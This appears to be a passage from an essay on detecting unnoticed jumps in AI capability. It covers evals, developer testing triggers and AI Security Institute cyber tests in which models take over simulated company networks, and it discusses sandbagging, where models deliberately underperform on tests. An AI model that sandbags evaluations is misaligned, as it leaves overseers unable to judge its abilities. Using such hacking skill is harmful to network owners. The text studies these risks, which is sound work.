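The episode suggests that having evals is not enough, since a company with many of them learned of the decline from its customers. It also supports using broad suites, because a wider set of tests revealed the harm from the writing instruction within days. It is only indirect evidence about missed improvements. A suite that doesn't test sessions left idle for an hour will miss a gain in those sessions as easily as a loss. But a 3% change is far smaller than a jump, so the postmortem does not show that Anthropic would have overlooked a jump.

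The largest difference is that users complain when something they rely on stops working. If Opus 4.7 had gained an ability that Claude Code concealed, nobody would have written to Anthropic about it, because nobody would have lost anything. User feedback, which eventually led to the fix in April, therefore reveals new abilities much less reliably than it reveals faults.

### What each method can detect

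Anthropic's guide to evals compares them with other ways of judging an agent, including production monitoring, which means tracking errors and other measurements while customers use the product. The guide is about quality in general. For the narrower purpose of finding a new ability, the methods compare roughly as follows:

| Method | Can it reveal an ability the product does not offer? | How soon | What it misses |
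|---|---|---|---|
| Evals | Yes, if someone has written a suitable task | Hours after a build appears | Goals nobody thought of and behaviour nobody scores |
| Production monitoring | Rarely, though refused requests show what customers want | After release | Whether an answer was right |
| A/B tests | No, because the team has to build the feature first | Days or weeks | The reason for a difference |
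| User feedback | Sometimes, if the product is open-ended | Days to months | Mild faults and anything users never try |
| Open-ended trials | Yes, including abilities nobody predicted | Hours to months | Gradual progress and anything the tester does not try |

Only evals and open-ended trials regularly test a new build on tasks that the product cannot do. An eval quickly and reliably shows whether the build has reached a goal, but only one the team already had in mind. A person experimenting may find something better that no one was looking for, or may spend a weekend on work that the old model could have done.

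Monitoring and A/B tests are more useful after someone has found the ability. They show whether customers use the new feature and whether it works on real requests. Evals cannot measure demand. Wu told Willison that she had not seen the point of letting people control Claude Code on their own computer from a phone. After the release, many users told her they plug in their laptops at night and carry on working from the sofa.

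### What it costs to find out late

Whether the premise about cost holds depends on the size of the suite and the value of the feature. Suppose the travel company spends $30,000 of an engineer's time writing its suite and $4,000 running it on each of five builds, or $50,000 in the first year. If the visa feature would earn $10,000 a month, the suite has to bring its launch forward by five months to pay for itself. At $50,000 a month, one month is enough. Many builds will contain no jump, and for some companies the suite will never find new abilities valuable enough to cover its cost, though it may still be worth having to catch regressions.

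Lambert cites an estimate that thorough runs of a modern eval suite for agents can cost more than $100,000. It costs almost nothing to write down every task a model fails and try it on later models, a habit that Willison learned from Mollick but had stopped practicing. A team that does this with each new build and reads the results carefully has most of what it needs, according to the argument. Automation becomes worthwhile as the number of features, builds and attempts grows. Willison would like AI companies to share the work by publishing, with each new model, prompts that the previous one failed and the new one handles.

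No published study appears to have measured whether teams with evals adopt new abilities sooner. Anthropic says these teams upgrade faster, but it bases this on its experience with customers, and it benefits when customers upgrade. Descript's quick assessment of Opus 4.6 shows what one well-prepared team can do, but there is no similar team to compare it with. Teams that build good eval suites probably also have more engineers and more interest in new models, so they might move faster even without the suites. A convincing study would have to control for these differences. It would also have to record when each team shipped features that a new model had made possible, because a team can switch to a model quickly without noticing its new abilities.

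## When the unnoticed ability is dangerous

If the travel company overlooks build C's skill with visa forms, it loses a few months' sales. But a developer that overlooks a harmful ability may release the model, or use it internally, with safeguards meant for a weaker one. Clark warned in 2023 that nobody could yet know all the plausible misuses of GPT-4.

An ability can also be dangerous well before it is reliable enough to sell. The company cannot sell six-city tours that come out right 61% of the time, because customers suffer from every failure. But someone breaking into a computer network can often try again after a failure, and will know when an attempt has worked, so one success in several attempts may be enough.

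The risk can also grow after a developer has assessed and released a build, so a safety assessment can be out of date within months even though the build hasn't changed. Outsiders may write a better harness, or computing may become cheap enough for them to let the model work much longer. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) adds that people without a tester's constraints may find approaches that the evaluators never tried.

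### Tests on simulated company networks

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models before and after release, has tracked their hacking ability since 2023. It started with questions in a chat window, then moved to security puzzles and finally to whole simulated networks, because models kept mastering the old tests. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that no model could solve an expert-level puzzle before April 2025, and that a year later Mythos Preview solved them 73% of the time.

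The Last Ones simulates a small, weakly defended company network. A full takeover requires 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a person 20 hours. Cooling Tower simulates an industrial control system. Zero Energy, the hardest of the three, simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research.

| Network | Build | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 |
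| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer build, May 2026 | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, April 2026 | None |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer build, May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

On The Last Ones, Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps and Mythos Preview completed 22. As with the travel company's tours, a moderate gain in steps was enough to go from never finishing to sometimes finishing. The institute allowed 100 million tokens per attempt, and Mythos Preview's results were still improving near that limit, so an attacker who could pay for more tokens might get further with the same model.

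*Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) quotes the May results from the institute's blog. They came from a newer build with the same name, so a customer or regulator who knew only the name would have thought the April scores still applied. The rise from three successes to six could easily be luck (p = 0.37). The successes on Cooling Tower matter more because no model had ever passed it before, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. Even ten failures do little to rule out a dangerous ability, which a single success is enough to demonstrate.

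#### Zero Energy

The institute warned in April that networks without defences would soon be too easy a test to tell the best models apart. It spent five months designing, building and securing a test network called Zero Energy. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre gave advice, and security experts reviewed the design. The institute had planted a weak route into an earlier test network, The Last Ones, but it planted none in Zero Energy, so a model had to find its own way in.

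The results in the table come from the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). A twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra ended early because of an unrelated infrastructure fault. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the median cost of a success was about $429 for GPT-6 Astra and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, whose best run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing.

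The conditions favoured the models. The institute switched off their cyber safeguards, and no security team was watching the network or responding. A configuration error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the institute had intended, though it gave them no login credentials. But the models had no internet access, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed under the same general conditions, although the institute says it might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

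Luck is very unlikely to explain the difference between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. Even if GPT-5.6 Sol had made only three attempts, the chance that all three failures among the 14 runs would be its own is 1 in 364 if the models were equally good. But these runs were all on one network, so they are weak evidence about other networks. In a broader test, the security company Irregular worked with OpenAI to run the same 226 challenges on both models. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (15%) and GPT-6 Astra solved 86 (38%).

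OpenAI had already seen signs of this jump in its own evals. On 7 August 2026, before Astra's release, it announced that it could not rule out that the model had reached "Critical", its highest level of cyber risk. A model is at that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a general goal. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, was one level lower. The institute's tests later supported the Critical rating, so repeated testing detected the jump both inside and outside the company. Still, the institute had expected Zero Energy to remain difficult for some time, and Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that the speed of progress surprised it.

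None of this measures how dangerous the public version is. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5% of a set of requests meant to get round its cyber safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI was able to improve the safeguards along with the ability because it knew about the ability before release.

### When developers have to test again

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, is the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. Anthropic promises a Risk Report every three to six months on all its public models. It also promises a separate analysis when it releases a model it judges significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed in public. If Anthropic determines that a model used only inside the company could pose significantly greater risks than those models, through sabotage or by automating research,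 it has 30 days to publish an analysis.

OpenAI ties its main assessments to releases. Its *Preparedness Framework* applies to each frontier model it plans to release, as well as to updates, agents or changes in how people can use a model that might take it past a danger threshold. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* describes combining tests that need few resources with less frequent "Deep Dives". An ability that only a deep dive would reveal could go unnoticed until the next one.

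In its first framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to run new tests at every sixfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better training methods) and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. In its February 2025 revision, it instead promised to test the most powerful models regularly and to test any model that showed an exceptional rise in ability. Anthropic made a similar change. Its October 2024 policy set triggers at a fourfold increase in effective compute and at six months of accumulated fine-tuning and elicitation, but its current timing rules give no amount of compute.

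The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, requires developers that sign it to make a full risk assessment before release and to run lighter tests at points they define by, for example, time, training compute or the number of people with access. They must also update their report to the EU's AI Office if a model's abilities change materially, including through new tools or more computing per answer. They must update the report for their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a document explaining how its practices fit the code and California's law on frontier AI.

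Each kind of trigger can miss something:

| Trigger | What can slip past it |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | A jump soon after the last assessment |
| A public release | A model used only inside the company, or a better harness written after release |
| Added compute | Gains from better prompts, tools or harnesses |
| A marked rise in ability | An ability that no test has detected |
| New tools or uses | A harness that outsiders build without telling the developer |

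A trigger based on ability works only if somebody notices the ability. Under Anthropic's policy, the 30-day period begins when the company determines that an internal model is riskier, so an unnoticed jump does not start that period. Anthropic makes a similar judgement about which internal models to include in its regular Risk Reports. A useful exception is that it must include any internal model it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research, whatever the tests show.

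Compute and calendar triggers take effect even when nobody suspects anything, which is a reason to regret the move away from compute thresholds. But they are crude. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in July and raised the alarm about Astra on 7 August, so a developer that tested only every three months could have missed the change between them for weeks. A sensible policy would require quick tests on every build and a full assessment at fixed intervals.

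Anthropic's policy also has no danger threshold specifically for cyberattacks, the field in which Mythos Preview made its best-known jump. Its four thresholds cover two levels of help with chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by misaligned AI, and automated research. Anthropic still tested the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks and withheld it, but a developer less interested in the subject could follow similar rules without running such tests.

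Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers are willing or required to hold it back "when something looks wrong". An ability that no one has noticed doesn't look wrong, so it gives developers no prompt to hold the model back.

### Can elicitation put a ceiling on risk?

The institute calls its Zero Energy results "a floor, not a ceiling", because a test shows only what a model managed on that occasion. To decide that a model is safe, a developer needs an upper limit on what the model can do. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, an essay from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, explains how strong elicitation could provide one.

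The method has four steps. The developer chooses a measure of harm, such as the number of hidden weaknesses a model plants in the company's software. It builds test tasks that resemble the real work, then uses elicitation to get the model to do as much damage in them as it can. Finally, it uses the results to estimate the most damage the model could do in real use. If that amount is tolerable, the developer has an argument that the model is safe.

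For misuse by people, the ceiling depends on how the testers' skill and effort compare with the attackers'. Redwood Research gives the example of a red team (a group playing the attackers) with 100 full-time contractors, which is probably larger and more skilled than all the lone terrorists who might use the model. If the team cannot cause serious harm with the model, the terrorists probably cannot either. The argument fails if the real attackers are stronger than the team, as a state's intelligence service might be.

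It also assumes that the model and the conditions of use stay fixed. No red team can anticipate everything researchers will invent over the next few years. Redwood Research proposes repeating the evaluation on the same model as harnesses and training methods improve, using the newly published methods each time. This protects people only if the developer still controls the model. Once a company has published a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), it can't withdraw the model after a bad result in a later test.

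#### When the model itself may be holding back

It is harder to estimate the upper limit of what a model might do on its own initiative, because the model may underperform in the test. It might do badly on purpose (sandbagging), avoid harmful tasks even after being trained to help with everything, or imitate a person when another method would work better. Developers can try to remove such behaviour by training the model on some dangerous tasks and then testing it on others.

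Training a model to stop holding back on tests works only if it also holds back on the training tasks. Suppose a developer has ten tasks and randomly assigns five to training and five to testing. If the model holds back only on the task about secretly cooperating with other AI systems, that task has an even chance of being in the test set. Training would then give the model no practice at the one task where it holds back, and its low test score would look reassuring even though it could do the task.

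Training can also fail because the people supervising it don't know what good performance looks like. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, AI agents checked their score about eight times as often as human experts did. A model trained to copy the experts might therefore do worse than one left to work in its own way. If the developer instead rewards good results, the model may avoid its best strategies, so that training never reinforces them.

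Researchers can test elicitation methods by training a model to hide a skill unless the prompt contains a password, then trying to recover the skill without the password. Success is encouraging, but the test only covers skills they already know the model has. A model that hides a skill on its own may also do so differently.

Redwood Research's essay considered the models of its time too weak for targeted sandbagging. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) still argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The limitations it lists for this analysis include the possibilities that these capabilities are stronger than Anthropic believes and that relevant abilities change suddenly with scale.

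A weaker kind of ceiling may be more realistic. A commenter on *Why are you sure that effective “evals” can exist even in principle?* proposes a forecast with a range instead of strict guarantees. If the top of the 95% range crosses a danger threshold, the developer treats the model as dangerous. The forecast has to allow for both luck and better elicitation in future. Even without better elicitation, the true success rate could still be about 3% after 100 failed attempts, and at that rate another 100 independent attempts would have a 95% chance of producing at least one success.

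### The dispute over whether an overhang is dangerous

*We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that developers move on to the next model before they understand the current one. Its author, who studied open models at the AI company Conjecture, notes that most of the abilities now known in GPT-3 were unknown when it was released. This is capability overhang in the broad sense, since it includes what further training could bring out. The author worries mainly about red lines, the levels of ability at which developers or governments have agreed to act. If tests draw out only part of a model's ability, its real ability may be far past a red line by the time its test score reaches that line.

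Several commenters doubted that the gap was large or growing. One thought it had shrunk or stayed level since GPT-4, because reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, now brings out much of what a model can do. Testers could then use a model's performance on tasks trained this way as a rough ceiling for messier work. Spending far more on computing might give a model the abilities of one released six to 12 months later, but at an impractical price. Another pointed out that METR had worked hard to improve its harnesses and gained little compared with waiting six months for a better model. A third asked for one concrete task that current models failed but would complete with better elicitation.

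The author replied that failing to think of an example proves little, because in three years people will know much more about using today's models, just as they had learned a great deal in the previous three. Another commenter suggested that the gap could widen gradually as models outgrow existing elicitation methods. This could happen without a model scheming, and the failure might look like an ordinary low score.

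Evidence from 2026 supports parts of both positions. METR's comparison of harnesses favours the doubters, as does Zero Energy, where the largest gain came with a new model. But special harnesses greatly improved Opus 4.6's results on one programming test and one puzzle game. The typical gap may well be small, but the average is the wrong figure to rely on, because a red line can fail if the gap is large in a single dangerous field.

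The commenters also argued about whether testers should publish strong elicitation work. One critic of METR and AI Village, a project that runs AI agents in public, thought such groups create false confidence when their elicitation is weak and help everyone build more capable AI when it is strong. The original post concedes part of this, because techniques that get more out of old models will often work on new ones.

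However, a commenter noted that METR's efforts were tiny compared with OpenAI's own further training of its models, which suggests that METR's publications add little to what developers can do. The AI Security Institute warns that without elicitation, testers may significantly underestimate what a skilled or malicious user could achieve. Another commenter thought it would be very useful to show policymakers that an old model could do something dangerous with a strange prompt, as long as the prompt stayed secret.

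That last suggestion avoids much of the dilemma. A tester can publish the score, the conditions and the cost, and give the prompts and harness only to the developer and the government. Outsiders then cannot check how good the elicitation was, so they have to trust the tester or a second team with access to the same material. This secrecy is justified for a working method of attack, though it would be needless for an abandoned travel feature. Restricting the material helps much less with models whose weights are already public, because their developers cannot add a safeguard to the copies people have downloaded.
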